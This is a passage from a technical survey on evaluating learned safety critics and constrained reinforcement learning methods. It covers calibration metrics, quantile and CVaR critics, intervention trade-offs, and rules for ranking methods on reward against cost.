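Here n_j is the number of predictions in bin j, p̄_j is their average and ȳ_j is the observed frequency. For a single prediction p_i, the outcome y_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better for both metrics.

Here is an invented critic tested on 1,000 states:

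| Predicted risk | States | Failures | Observed risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 1% | 0 points |
| 5% | 100 | 12 | 12% | 7 points |
| 40% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.017. It is this low because four fifths of the weight is on states where almost nothing goes wrong, while the critic is off by 0.07 and 0.10 in the two bins that matter for safety. An ECE for a safety critic is therefore hard to interpret without its reliability diagram.

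The critic's Brier score is 0.041. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), which trains critics for language-model agents, splits the score into the squared error of the predicted probabilities and the uncertainty of the outcomes. If every state in a bin has the observed risk shown for that bin in the table, the prediction error is only 0.0015. The other 0.039 comes from the uncertainty of the outcomes and would remain even with perfect predictions.

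Because 50 of the 1,000 runs failed, a critic that predicted 5% for every state would have an ECE of zero, but it would be useless for choosing between actions. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik et al., 2019) therefore also calls for *sharpness*, meaning probabilities close to 0 or 1 where possible. The Brier score rewards both calibration and sharpness, but the constant prediction scores 0.0475, not much worse than 0.041. When failures are rare, researchers should report the score of a constant prediction alongside the critic's.

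Many evaluations of safety critics measure ranking or classification instead of calibration. A common ranking measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen safe case. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) tests whether its critic ranks states followed by an unsafe event within 100 control steps (two seconds) as riskier than other states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports accuracy, false-positive and false-negative rates, and the warning time before a fall. On flat ground, its critic predicted falls about 30 steps ahead, compared with 12 for an earlier method. None of these measures shows whether failures occur in about 5% of the cases where a critic predicts a 5% risk.

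A predictor can rank outcomes well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, trained a collision predictor for simulated robot arms with and without a calibration term in the loss. Adding the term barely changed AUROC, from 0.87 to 0.88, but reduced ECE from 0.14 to 0.04. The Brier score with the term was 0.08. About 12% of their examples were collisions, so always predicting a 12% chance of collision would score about 0.106. One of their baselines did worse than this, scoring 0.12.

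Their main safety statistic, the share of collisions that the predictor misses, is harder to trust. They report it at a fixed recall of 0.90, which by definition means missing 10%, yet the values range from 14% to 88%. They explain that they chose the threshold on separate data, but that would hardly move random guessing from 10% to 88%. (The name of this error also varies. Zhong and colleagues call a missed failure a false negative, while Mao and colleagues call it a false positive because they predict safety.)

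Overestimating risk is usually less harmful than underestimating it. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes a one-sided standard: events predicted to be safe with probability p should be safe at least that often. The invented critic fails this standard in the 5% bin and passes in the 40% bin. A critic that always predicts certain failure would also pass, so the standard is only useful together with a measure of sharpness or of the agent's return.

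### Safety critics and discounted failure

SQRL, an early method with a learned safety critic, comes from Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*. The agent first trains somewhere failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, and then learns a new task while the critic blocks risky actions. An episode ends when the agent fails. The critic learns from

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \bigl(1-I(s)\bigr)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\bigr],$$

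where I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. SQRL gives zero probability to actions whose score is above a threshold ε and samples from the rest.

Srinivasan and colleagues describe this score as an estimate of the probability of future failure, but the discount factor γ makes it lower than that probability, especially when failure is many steps away. If failure is certain in exactly 20 steps and γ is 0.95, the score is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. A 38% chance of failing at the next step has nearly the same score. With a threshold of 0.1, an action that leads to certain failure 45 steps later would pass.

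The critic's discounted score is only the probability that the agent fails before an artificial random cutoff, which has a 5% chance of arriving at each step (γ = 0.95). Even a perfect critic would therefore look badly calibrated if its scores were compared with the plain failure rate. Researchers can instead give each run a value of γ^k if it fails after k steps and 0 if it never fails, then compare the average with the critic's prediction. Designers who want the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps can train the critic to predict it without discounting.

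Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, avoid the discount in a different way. Under a fixed policy, the chance of surviving t steps from state x eventually behaves like

$$c\,\phi(x)\,g^{\,t},$$

where g is the long-run chance of surviving each further step, φ(x) compares the safety of different states, and c is a constant. At g = 0.999, the factor g^t falls to 0.37 after 1,000 steps. Their method learns g and φ together. The score φ is still only relative, because they scale its largest value to 1, so it needs the constant c before anyone can read it as a probability. In four simulated tasks, the method balanced reward and survival better than three baselines. Jang and colleagues credit more accurate safety assessment, but the comparison measures reward and steps before failure, which doesn't test calibration.

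*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate risk. An extra term in the critic's loss raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. The agent samples actions until it finds one whose predicted risk is below a threshold. Across five simulated robot domains, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

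That figure is a maximum, and it is weak evidence about the critic's probabilities. In the practical version that Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe, the agent draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, even if none is below the threshold. That step depends only on the ranking of the predictions, but their level still matters for the policy update, where the overestimate acts as a safety margin.

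### Quantiles and worst-case critics

A critic that predicts a distribution of cost usually predicts its quantiles, as COX-Q's critics do. McCarthy and colleagues describe the training loss, which penalizes underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 90% quantile, it penalizes an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles at the value that the cost exceeds one time in ten.

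The *coverage test* checks whether the realized discounted cost exceeds the predicted 90% quantile in about 10% of runs. As in the rollout test for mean bias, researchers run a frozen policy from many states, then count how often the cost exceeds the quantile. If it does so in 180 of 1,000 independent runs, the quantile is too low, because the expected count is 100 and chance would rarely move it by more than 20. Researchers can repeat the test at other levels, such as 50% and 99%, and plot the results like a reliability diagram.

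Checking whether costs exceed a critic's predicted 90% quantile in 10% of runs can give misleading results in two ways. If 95% of runs have zero cost, the correct 90% quantile is zero and the cost exceeds it in only 5% of runs, so a perfect critic seems too cautious. Errors in different states can also cancel, as they can in the average bias. For example, if half the runs start near hazards, and the cost exceeds the predicted quantile in 20% of those runs and in none of the others, the overall rate is still exactly 10%.

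Worst-case methods use the upper quantiles to constrain the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which for the worst share α of outcomes is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where F_C^{-1}(u) is the u-quantile of the cost C. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, but its CVaR for the worst 10% is 100.

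The best-known method of this kind is WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), from 2021. It applies a Lagrange multiplier to the critic's estimate of the cost's CVaR instead of its mean. The first version models the cost as a normal distribution, so the CVaR of the worst 10% is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the standard deviation is 30 and the formula gives 62.7, but the true value is 100. This example is the least favourable case for the formula, but navigation costs do tend to have many zeros and a long tail. A later version learns quantiles instead of assuming a normal distribution.

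WCSAC also sets the multiplier from the critic's estimate, so underestimating the tail of the cost distribution weakens the penalty, as underestimating the mean does in other methods. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya make this criticism in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) and instead set the multiplier from the measured costs of recent episodes.

Testing a critic like WCSAC's requires comparing its predicted CVaR with the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, as well as checking coverage. Coverage measures how often the cost exceeds the predicted 90% quantile but not by how much, so a quantile of 20 passes whether the costs above it are 30 or 300. With 100 runs from one state, the worst 10% contains only ten costs. If those have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of their average is at least 6.

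Researchers can check CVaR predictions with only one run per state if they pool the results from many states. For each run with cost C and predicted 90% quantile q, they compute q + 10 × max(C − q, 0), then compare the average with the average predicted CVaR. If q is 20 and one run in ten exceeds it, by 15 on average, the result is 35. An error in q can only raise the result, so it can't hide an underestimated tail.

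Even a critic that predicts tail costs perfectly doesn't guarantee that the worst episodes stay within the cost limit. Suppose half the starting positions always lead to a cost of 0 and the other half always lead to 50. The CVaR from each start is 0 or 50, which averages 25, but the worst 10% of all episodes cost 50. So a method that limits the average of the critic's tail estimates can exceed the limit in its worst episodes. Discounting also makes the critic's estimates differ from the costs of whole episodes. For these reasons, Tetteh and Fleming treat the critic's estimate and the tail of complete test episodes as different quantities.

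In tests of five standard methods on three navigation tasks, with 100 test episodes per run, the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes (CVaR) was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit of 25. On Point Goal, CPO had a mean cost of 19, below the limit, but a CVaR of 139. Stronger constraints on that task, including a quantile critic that penalized each action's predicted tail cost, pushed return towards zero but left CVaR above about 130.

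WCSAC met the tail limit on the HalfCheetah and Ant velocity tasks but not on Walker2d or Hopper. Tetteh and Fleming's quantile method met it on HalfCheetah and Hopper in every run, and still did when the actor used the average of all the quantiles instead of the highest quarter, so modelling the tail was evidently not what made those policies safe. The navigation failures are harder to interpret because the experiments don't compare the critic's quantiles with rollouts. The critic's estimates may have been wrong, or the task may leave little room for policies that are both safe and useful.

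Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, made that comparison, but for reward in small arcade games. He looked for states where the learned distributions implied that one of the top two actions was riskier, restarted the game from those states, and ran each action 2,000 times. Across three standard algorithms, the rollouts refuted 40% to 95% of the strongest of these predictions and confirmed almost none. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and every future gave the same return, but the network still predicted a range of returns.

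The test works, since it confirmed 97% of the claims in a simple game with known gambles. Choosing actions by predicted CVaR gave mixed results. In Breakout, one algorithm picked the truly safer action 81% of the time this way, compared with 44% for choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, the figures were 34% and 63%.

Prasad's arcade games had hardly any real differences in risk, so the results may be too pessimistic for tasks with frequent hazards. When he tried recalibration, the best correction shrank the strongest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their size, and the network then passed because it no longer predicted any difference in risk. This could also happen in other tasks. Prasad also found that copying the simulator copies its random number generator, so every restarted run has the same future unless each copy gets a new seed. Omitting the new seeds would invalidate a coverage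 test without causing any visible error.

### Calibrated predictions for image-controlled systems

Mao and colleagues tested how well recalibration works with a fixed controller. Their predictors take recent camera images as input and estimate the chance that the system will be safe a given number of steps later. Safe means staying on the track in a simulated racing game, keeping the pole within 6 degrees of vertical in cart pole, and staying in the right-hand lane for Donkey Car, a small physical car.

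They tried seven recalibration methods on held-out data and kept whichever gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). The simplest, *temperature scaling*, divides the network's raw scores by one constant, which pulls overconfident probabilities towards 50%. *Isotonic regression*, which worked best for the racing game, fits a non-decreasing step function from predicted probability to observed frequency. A combination of nearly non-decreasing fits worked best for the other two. The remaining four methods were logistic calibration, beta calibration, histogram binning and a Bayesian form of binning.

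These are the ECE values for their simplest image network at the shortest and longest horizons:

| Task | Steps ahead | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 60 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Racing game | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Cart pole | 10 | 0.135 | 0.003 |
| Cart pole | 30 | 0.739 | 0.006 |
| Donkey Car | 30 | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 |

Recalibration lowered ECE in 71 of 72 combinations of network, task and horizon. After recalibration, the physical car still had the largest error in this table. Part of the initial error probably comes from training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. If only 5% of real cases are unsafe, a network trained this way predicts a 50% risk for a typical case, which recalibration can easily correct.

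The sizes of the improvements deserve some caution because several of the reported Brier scores are too low for the ECEs reported with them. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE on the same predictions. For cart pole at 30 steps, an ECE of 0.739 requires a Brier score of at least 0.546, but the reported score is 0.190. The two measures may come from different data or calculations.

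Mao and colleagues also put *conformal bounds* on the remaining error. They sort predictions into bins of equal size, draw many random samples from each bin, and record the gap between average predicted and observed safety in each sample. They set each bin's bound so that about 95% of these gaps don't exceed it. On test data, the bounds contained the actual error 96% of the time for the racing game and cart pole, and 99% of the time for Donkey Car.

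The bounds averaged 0.092, 0.041 and 0.063 for the three systems. For the racing game, a predicted safety of 95% therefore comes with an interval that extends down to about 86%, which means a failure risk of up to about 14% instead of 5%. The guarantee covers averages within a bin, not individual predictions, and requires new data to come from the same distribution as the calibration data. On images that differed strongly from the training data, the standard classifier for the racing game misclassified 53% of unsafe images as safe. Adapting the classifier to each new image reduced this rate to 7%.

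### Predicting a failure and preventing it

An accurate warning helps only if the response to it works. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Intervention Paradox*, using language-model agents on multi-step tasks. A small critic model read each agent's progress and predicted whether the task would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks.

When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or kept the action and added a warning. The experiment tested each response with both the critic's raw probabilities and temperature-scaled ones. Temperature scaling lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.245 to 0.136 for one of the three agents and from 0.355 to 0.150 for another, but hardly changed it for the third.

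On a set of multi-step questions, all four versions lowered the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. GLM-4.7's success rate went from 70% to between 67% and 70%. The clearest gain was on simulated household tasks, where Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. The calibrated critic did better than the uncalibrated one in nine of 18 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

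Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with a second two-by-two table, which sorts tasks by whether the agent succeeds with and without intervention. If p is the failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils, then

$$\Delta_{\text{success}} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if p is above d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 household tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, so the threshold was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention helped. The estimate of d is shaky, since an agent that fails 89% of 50 tasks has only about five successes to spoil.

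By the same arithmetic, intervening can easily do more harm than good when a robot is already fairly safe. If the robot fails in 2% of episodes and an intervention prevents 80% of those failures, the intervention causes more failures than it prevents if it makes the robot fail in more than 1.6% of the other episodes. A better critic can lower this rate by avoiding false alarms, but it can't help much if braking or switching controllers is dangerous. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would have raised their agents' success by only 4 to 8 points.

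The lesson applies most directly to methods that block or replace actions, such as SQRL, because in constrained RL the critic can also change the policy during training without interrupting any actions. Testing these methods requires running the same policy from the same starting states with and without intervention, and counting both the failures that intervention prevents and those it causes. Zhong and colleagues' robot-arm results illustrate why the response to a warning matters. Choosing actions at random but rejecting those that failed fixed geometric and physical checks led to collisions in 7% of episodes. Choosing actions with the learned predictor and no such checks led to collisions in 9%, though the random version succeeded in only 31% of its tasks.

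### When the policy keeps changing

Mao and colleagues could collect calibration data once because their controllers never changed. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (2022) could do the same because it predicts whether a fixed policy will reach a target. It reports ECEs of 0.013 and 0.004 in its two domains. In constrained RL, each policy update changes the states the agent visits and the true risk of each action, so a reliability diagram from epoch 10 may be wrong by epoch 20.

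Training can also exploit the errors of a critic that is calibrated on average. Suppose the critic assigns a 5% risk to a large group of actions, half of which have a true risk of 2% and half 8%. The critic is perfectly calibrated on data that contain both halves equally. But if the riskier actions are shortcuts that earn more reward, the actor will shift towards them, and the failure rate will rise to 8% while the predicted risk stays at 5%. This is a good reason to measure calibration on the actions the current policy selects rather than on the whole replay buffer.

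Conformal guarantees have the same problem. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) builds conformal calibration of quantiles into the training of a reinforcement learning agent, but warns that coverage may fail because the method assumes that data seen in calibration and in use have similar distributions. Malik and colleagues' procedure is a more practical starting point. After every round of data collection, it splits the data into a training set and a calibration set, retrains the model that predicts the next state, and recalibrates it. On HalfCheetah, their agent needed half as many samples as the leading method of the time. A safety critic could follow the same schedule, but its calibration would still be slightly out of date after the next update.

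A workable test would repeat the rollouts over a fixed horizon at several points in training, using one state from each episode to keep the outcomes independent. Measuring a 5% risk with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 such states in the bin for that risk level alone.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which learns constraints from expert behaviour, shows that calibration can be measured frequently. It computes ECE at every training episode from 500 simulated trajectories, using five bins. However, half of those trajectories satisfy the constraint and half violate it. A network calibrated on this balanced set would greatly overestimate the risk of a policy that violates the constraint in only 5% of its episodes.

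## Comparing methods on reward and safety together

Papers on constrained methods usually end by naming the best one, which requires a rule for combining reward and cost. The choice is easy only when one method *dominates* the other by earning more reward at the same or lower cost. On Level 2 of Point Goal in CRAX, FOCOPS dominates unconstrained PPO. It doesn't dominate P3O, which earns less reward (64.1 against 73.3) but at a slightly lower cost (23.4 against 24.6). Dominance also can't rule out most policies that are useless, because a robot that never moves has zero cost and only another zero-cost method can dominate it.

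### The highest reward within the limit

One rule, based on the constrained problem itself, is to discard every method whose cost is above the limit and rank the rest by reward. Belouadah and colleagues rank their final results this way and treat any method above the limit as performing poorly, regardless of its reward. The rule's main advantage is that it needs no exchange rate between reward and cost.

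One of its two weaknesses is that it gives no credit for staying well below the cost limit. On Level 1 of Point Circle in CRAX, CRPO earns a reward of 114.5 at a cost of 24.7, and the fixed-penalty baseline PPOCost earns 103.8 at a cost of 11.9. CRPO ranks higher, but many engineers would give up 9% of the reward to halve the cost.

CRAX requires a cost strictly below 25, so tiny differences in cost near that limit can decide which method wins. On Level 1 of Point Goal, FOCOPS earns a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and loses to PPO-Lagrangian, which earns 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. On Level 3 of Reach, FOCOPS wins with a reward of 125.4 because CRPO, which earns 140.0, has a cost that rounds to 25.0 and misses the limit.

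### Wins and safe results in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues apply this rule to eight tasks at three levels each, for a total of 24 task-level pairs. A method *wins* a pair if it has the highest reward of all the methods with a cost below 25. They also report the percentage of pairs in which each method's cost was below 25.

The table gives both counts and two more calculations from their detailed results. The first repeats the counts with the pass mark raised from 25 to 27. The second divides each safe reward by the best safe reward on that pair, scores unsafe results as zero, and averages the scores. This average leaves out Level 3 of Spider Lift, where the best safe reward was only 0.1.

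| Method | Wins | Safe pairs | Wins, pass mark 27 | Safe pairs, pass mark 27 | Average share of best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 17 (71%) | 7 | 21 | 0.56 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 (83%) | 6 | 23 | 0.42 |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 (58%) | 5 | 21 | 0.32 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 (96%) | 1 | 24 | 0.57 |
| PPO, ignoring cost | 2 | 3 (12%) | 2 | 3 | 0.13 |
| PID variant | 1 | 19 (79%) | 1 | 24 | 0.50 |
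| PPOCost | 1 | 12 (50%) | 1 | 12 | 0.41 |
| Sauté | 1 | 6 (25%) | 1 | 6 | 0.19 |

P3O has the most wins, and PPO-Lagrangian has the most safe pairs. Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest baselines, a judgment that gives more weight to wins than to safe pairs. PPO-Lagrangian is marginally ahead of P3O by average share of the best safe reward because, although it rarely comes first, it almost never scores zero. With the pass mark at 27, P3O leads on that measure too, by 0.65 to 0.59.

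A count of wins doesn't measure how much a method won by or whether the winning policy was any good. One of P3O's eight wins is Level 3 of Spider Lift, where its reward was only 0.1. PPO, which optimizes reward without the constraint, earned 15.6 there. PPO also has as many wins as PPO-Lagrangian because it won two tasks where the limit didn't bind.

A method's number of wins also depends on the other methods and the tasks in the comparison. Without FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian would have five wins instead of two, even though its own results would be the same. Seven of P3O's wins are on locomotion tasks, where FOCOPS has none. On the nine navigation pairs (Goal, Push and Circle), FOCOPS wins five and P3O wins one, so a benchmark with more navigation tasks would probably have ranked FOCOPS first.

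The percentage of safe pairs has the opposite weakness, because it ignores reward. PPO-Lagrangian's result on Level 3 of Spider Lift counts as safe with a reward of 0.0. FOCOPS earned less than a fifth of the best safe reward in at least nine of its 20 safe pairs. The percentage also counts small violations the same as large ones. The PID variant was unsafe in five pairs, but its cost never exceeded 26.5, so with a pass mark of 27 it is safe in every pair. Raising the pass mark to 27 doesn't change PPOCost's percentage, because all its violations were large, with costs of up to 418.

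### Strict cut-offs and statistical tests

Belouadah and colleagues' results on the Ant velocity task show that a comparison of methods can depend heavily on how small violations are treated. The cost limit is 25, and each ± is a 95% confidence interval based on five seeds. The last three columns show the results of applying different rules to the same costs.

| Method | Return | Cost | Average at or below 25 | Not shown to exceed 25 | Shown to be at or below 25 |
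|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 3,232 | 24.5 ± 0.3 | pass | pass | pass |
| PID variant | 3,190 | 25.3 ± 0.4 | fail | pass | fail |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,134 | 24.3 ± 1.7 | pass | pass | fail |
| CPO | 3,056 | 19.6 ± 1.1 | pass | pass | pass |

CSPO ranks first under all three rules, but the second-place method differs. PPO-Lagrangian is second under a strict cut-off. The PID variant is second if a method fails only when its whole interval is above the limit, and CPO is second if a method passes only when its whole interval is within the limit.

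The strict cut-off is hard to defend on this task. The PID variant exceeds the limit by 0.3, or about one extra step of speeding every three episodes. Its interval runs from 24.9 to 25.7, so the true average may be within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian passes even though its interval extends higher, to 26.0.

On Car Goal, PPO-Lagrangian has a higher return than CSPO (27.7 against 27.1), but CSPO ranks first because PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 26.8 ± 2.0 is above the cut-off of 25. The data don't establish either the violation or the higher return, because the cost interval includes 25 and the return intervals overlap.

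The argument for strict cut-offs is that a limit should be enforced exactly as stated. Everyone can then apply the rule in the same way, and nobody can relax it after seeing the results. An informal tolerance would also become the new target. If reviewers accepted costs up to 27, developers could train with a limit of 27 and earn a little more reward.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, go further and argue that the limit should be zero when a cost means catastrophic failure. They say a limit of 25 confuses the safety requirement with a setting of the algorithm. This argument is convincing for collisions with people, but less so for the velocity tasks, where a cost of 1 means one time step slightly above a speed threshold.

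The argument for a statistical test is that a measured cost is only an estimate. A Lagrangian method that works as intended settles near the limit of 25, so its measured cost will be slightly above the limit about half the time. A strict cut-off therefore ranks methods partly by luck. The limit is also a benchmark convention, and nothing in the tasks makes a cost of 25.3 much worse than 24.9.

However, a test that passes every method not shown to exceed the limit gives researchers an incentive to do fewer training runs. Suppose a method has a cost of 32 ± 8 after a few runs. It passes because its interval reaches down to 24. If more runs narrow the estimate to 32 ± 3, it fails.

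Requiring evidence that the cost is within the limit reverses this incentive, since more data help a safe method pass. This seems the better default for a safety claim. But most methods that settle at the limit will fail such a test, however many runs they have, because their true cost leaves no margin for estimation error.

A reasonable compromise is to state the largest tolerable excess before the experiment, then require the whole interval to be below the limit plus that margin. With a margin of 1, the PID variant would pass on Ant and PPO-Lagrangian would be borderline. On Car Goal, PPO-Lagrangian would fail. The margin has to apply only to the evaluation, because if developers also train towards the higher figure, they have simply raised the limit.

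### Cost removed per unit of reward lost

Another approach measures how efficiently a method trades reward for safety. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use such a measure to rank methods that never observe the cost and have to infer what is safe from 40 human demonstrations. Their *trade-off ratio* compares a method A with an unconstrained baseline B:

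$$\rho = \frac{(C_B - C_A)/C_B}{(R_B - R_A)/R_B},$$

where C is average cost and R is average reward. It is the percentage of cost removed for each percentage of reward lost. They treat methods with a higher cost than the baseline as invalid.

The ratio doesn't include the cost limit, so it can prefer an unsafe method. Suppose the baseline has a reward of 100 and a cost of 100, and the limit is 25:

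| Method | Reward | Cost | Cost removed | Reward lost | Ratio | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 99 | 60 | 40% | 1% | 40 | no |
| Large change | 90 | 20 | 80% | 10% | 8 | yes |

The method that makes a small change scores five times as high, but its cost is more than twice the limit. Small changes generally score better on the ratio because the first reductions in cost often sacrifice little reward. A robot can avoid the hazards at the edge of its route with a slight turn, but avoiding the last few may require a much longer route.

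The problem also appears in the published results. Papadopoulos and Vouros rank their own method, SafeQIL, first on Point Goal with a ratio of 0.38. It removed 30.4% of the baseline's cost but also 80.8% of its reward, ending with a reward of 5.3 and a cost of 34.2, which would count as unsafe under the usual limit of 25. The human demonstrator earned a reward of 11.4 at zero cost, a ratio of 1.71, so a much better policy was possible.

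The ratio can also fail when a method is better than the baseline on both reward and cost. On Level 1 of Point Goal in CRAX, PPO earns a reward of 36.6 with a cost of 100.4. PPO-Lagrangian removes 75% of that cost and loses 6% of the reward, so its ratio is about 12. FOCOPS also removes 75% of the cost but gains 1.6% in reward. Its ratio is about −46 because the reward loss in the denominator is negative. If FOCOPS had earned exactly the same reward as PPO, the ratio would be undefined.

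A small baseline reward is also a problem because it inflates the percentage loss. On Car Push, unconstrained SAC earns only 1.50. One method ends at −9.05, which is a reward loss of 703% under the formula. A difference of just 0.15 in reward would change the loss by 10 percentage points.

#### The variant that penalizes variance

Papadopoulos and Vouros also calculate a "robust" ratio, which adds one standard deviation to each average cost and subtracts one standard deviation from each average reward, including the baseline's. The standard deviations are across three seeds. If two methods both have an average cost of 50, with standard deviations of 5 and 40, the formula uses costs of 55 and 90.

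This changes the order on Car Button, where the table compares SafeQIL with SAC-GAIL, a method that imitates the demonstrations:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Ordinary ratio | Robust ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | −3.8 ± 3.1 | 70.1 ± 73.0 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.1 ± 4.7 | 98.2 ± 81.5 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros use the robust ratio to justify choosing SafeQIL on this task. The ratio penalizes variance, which is sensible because a method that is safe with one seed and dangerous with another is hard to trust. But both methods have costs far above 25, and SafeQIL's reward is negative.

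Calling the adjusted costs worst-case estimates is too strong. If results across seeds followed a normal distribution, about one seed in six would have a cost more than one standard deviation above the average. Three seeds also give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. Variation between seeds' average costs gives little information about rare, very costly episodes within a run.

Adjusting the baseline adds a further distortion. If a method has a cost of 60 with no variation and the baseline has a cost of 100, the method reduces the cost by 40%. If the baseline has a standard deviation of 20, the adjustment raises its cost to 120 and the reduction becomes 50%, although the method is no safer.

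The ratio would be less misleading if it applied only to methods within the limit. But reward alone can rank those methods, and unlike the ratio, it still works when a method outperforms the baseline.

### Counting safe completions

For tasks with a clear goal, researchers can count the episodes that succeed safely. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, define the *safe goal count* as the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal and every episodic cost stays within its limit:

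$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl(\text{goal reached in episode } i \;\text{ and }\; C_j(\tau_i)\le d_j \text{ for every constraint } j\bigr).$$

The indicator **1** is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise, and C_j(τ_i) is the cost of episode i under constraint j. They also report the plain *goal count*, which includes unsafe arrivals.

Both idle and reckless agents score poorly on the safe goal count. In the driving experiment, for example, none of ORAC's 887 timeouts in Overtaking would have counted as a success.

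Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR and SafeDQN in a simple maze with one, two or three rooms. SafeDSR, their own method, separates learning where its actions lead from learning the rewards and costs found there. SafeDQN is a simpler version without this separation. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and each step inside a marked area costs 1, with a limit of 5 per episode. The table shows averages over the middle half of ten seeds after 500,000 steps.

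| Method | One room: goals | One room: safe goals | Two rooms: goals | Two rooms: safe goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25,754 | 1,012 | 10,034 | 3.5 |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | 7,514 | 6,899 | 15 | 0 |
| SafeDQN | 15,966 | 8,164 | 1,213 | 98 |
| SafeDSR | 6,714 | 3,792 | 3,491 | 2,138 |

PPO-Lagrangian reaches the goal most often in both mazes, but in the two-room maze it almost never does so safely. Its final policies there had an average cost of about 37, more than seven times the limit. SafeDSR is clearly the best method in that maze, but its advantage may be overstated because Girstl and colleagues tuned it and ran most of the other methods with default settings.

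An agent can reach the goal safely many times and still be unreliable. In one room, SafeDQN had the most safe goals, but it also reached the goal unsafely about 7,800 times. TRPO with a PID multiplier had 16% fewer safe goals and only about 600 unsafe ones. An engineer training on a real robot would probably prefer the TRPO agent. Researchers can divide safe goals by all episodes to get the success rate, and they should report unsafe episodes separately.

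The count also treats all failures alike. In two rooms, PCPO and TRPO with a PID multiplier both scored zero. PCPO had an average final cost of 330, while TRPO with a PID multiplier had an average final cost of zero because it avoided the marked area and rarely reached the goal.

The count covers all of training, so it reflects both how fast a method learns and how good its final policy is. Girstl and colleagues therefore also plot the *safe goal rate*, a moving average of how often the agent succeeds safely. In the one-room maze, the methods with a PID multiplier finished above 80%, while SafeDSR and SafeDQN settled at around 70%.

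The count is stricter than the constraint most of these methods are trained to satisfy. Suppose a policy always reaches the goal, with a cost of zero in 80% of episodes and 25 in the rest. Its average cost is 5, which satisfies the constraint, but the count excludes a fifth of its successes. A method that limits average cost can therefore score lower than one that limits the cost of each episode, even when it satisfies the constraint it was trained on.

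#### Safe reward and safety probability

Wagner and colleagues use two similar measures for their zero-cost setting. *Safety probability* is the share of episodes that incur no cost. *Safe reward* is the average return over all episodes, with the return counted as zero for any episode that incurs a cost.

The results for SB-TRPO show how permissive a limit of 25 on average cost can be. On the second constrained level of Point Goal, its average cost was 18, which would count as safe in most benchmarks. But its safety probability was 0.68, so about a third of its episodes included a violation.

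Ranking methods by safe reward can still favour dangerous policies. FOCOPS had a higher safe reward than SB-TRPO on that task, 2.2 against 1.6, although only 34% of its episodes were safe. Wagner and colleagues therefore consider only methods with a safety probability of at least 50% when they mark the best safe reward. This again imposes a hard cut-off, which PPO-Lagrangian misses on the same task with 47%.

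Setting unsafe returns to zero also means that a violation improves the score when the return is negative. On the Swimmer velocity task, PCPO had an average return of −8.2 and a safety probability of 0.13, but its safe reward was 5. Replacing unsafe returns with the worst return on the task would avoid this.

The comparison also puts Lagrangian methods at a disadvantage because they ran with a cost limit of zero. Since costs can't be negative, the multiplier λ can rise but never fall. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this. Their results are good evidence about which methods suit a zero-cost requirement, but weaker evidence about how they compare at a limit of 25.

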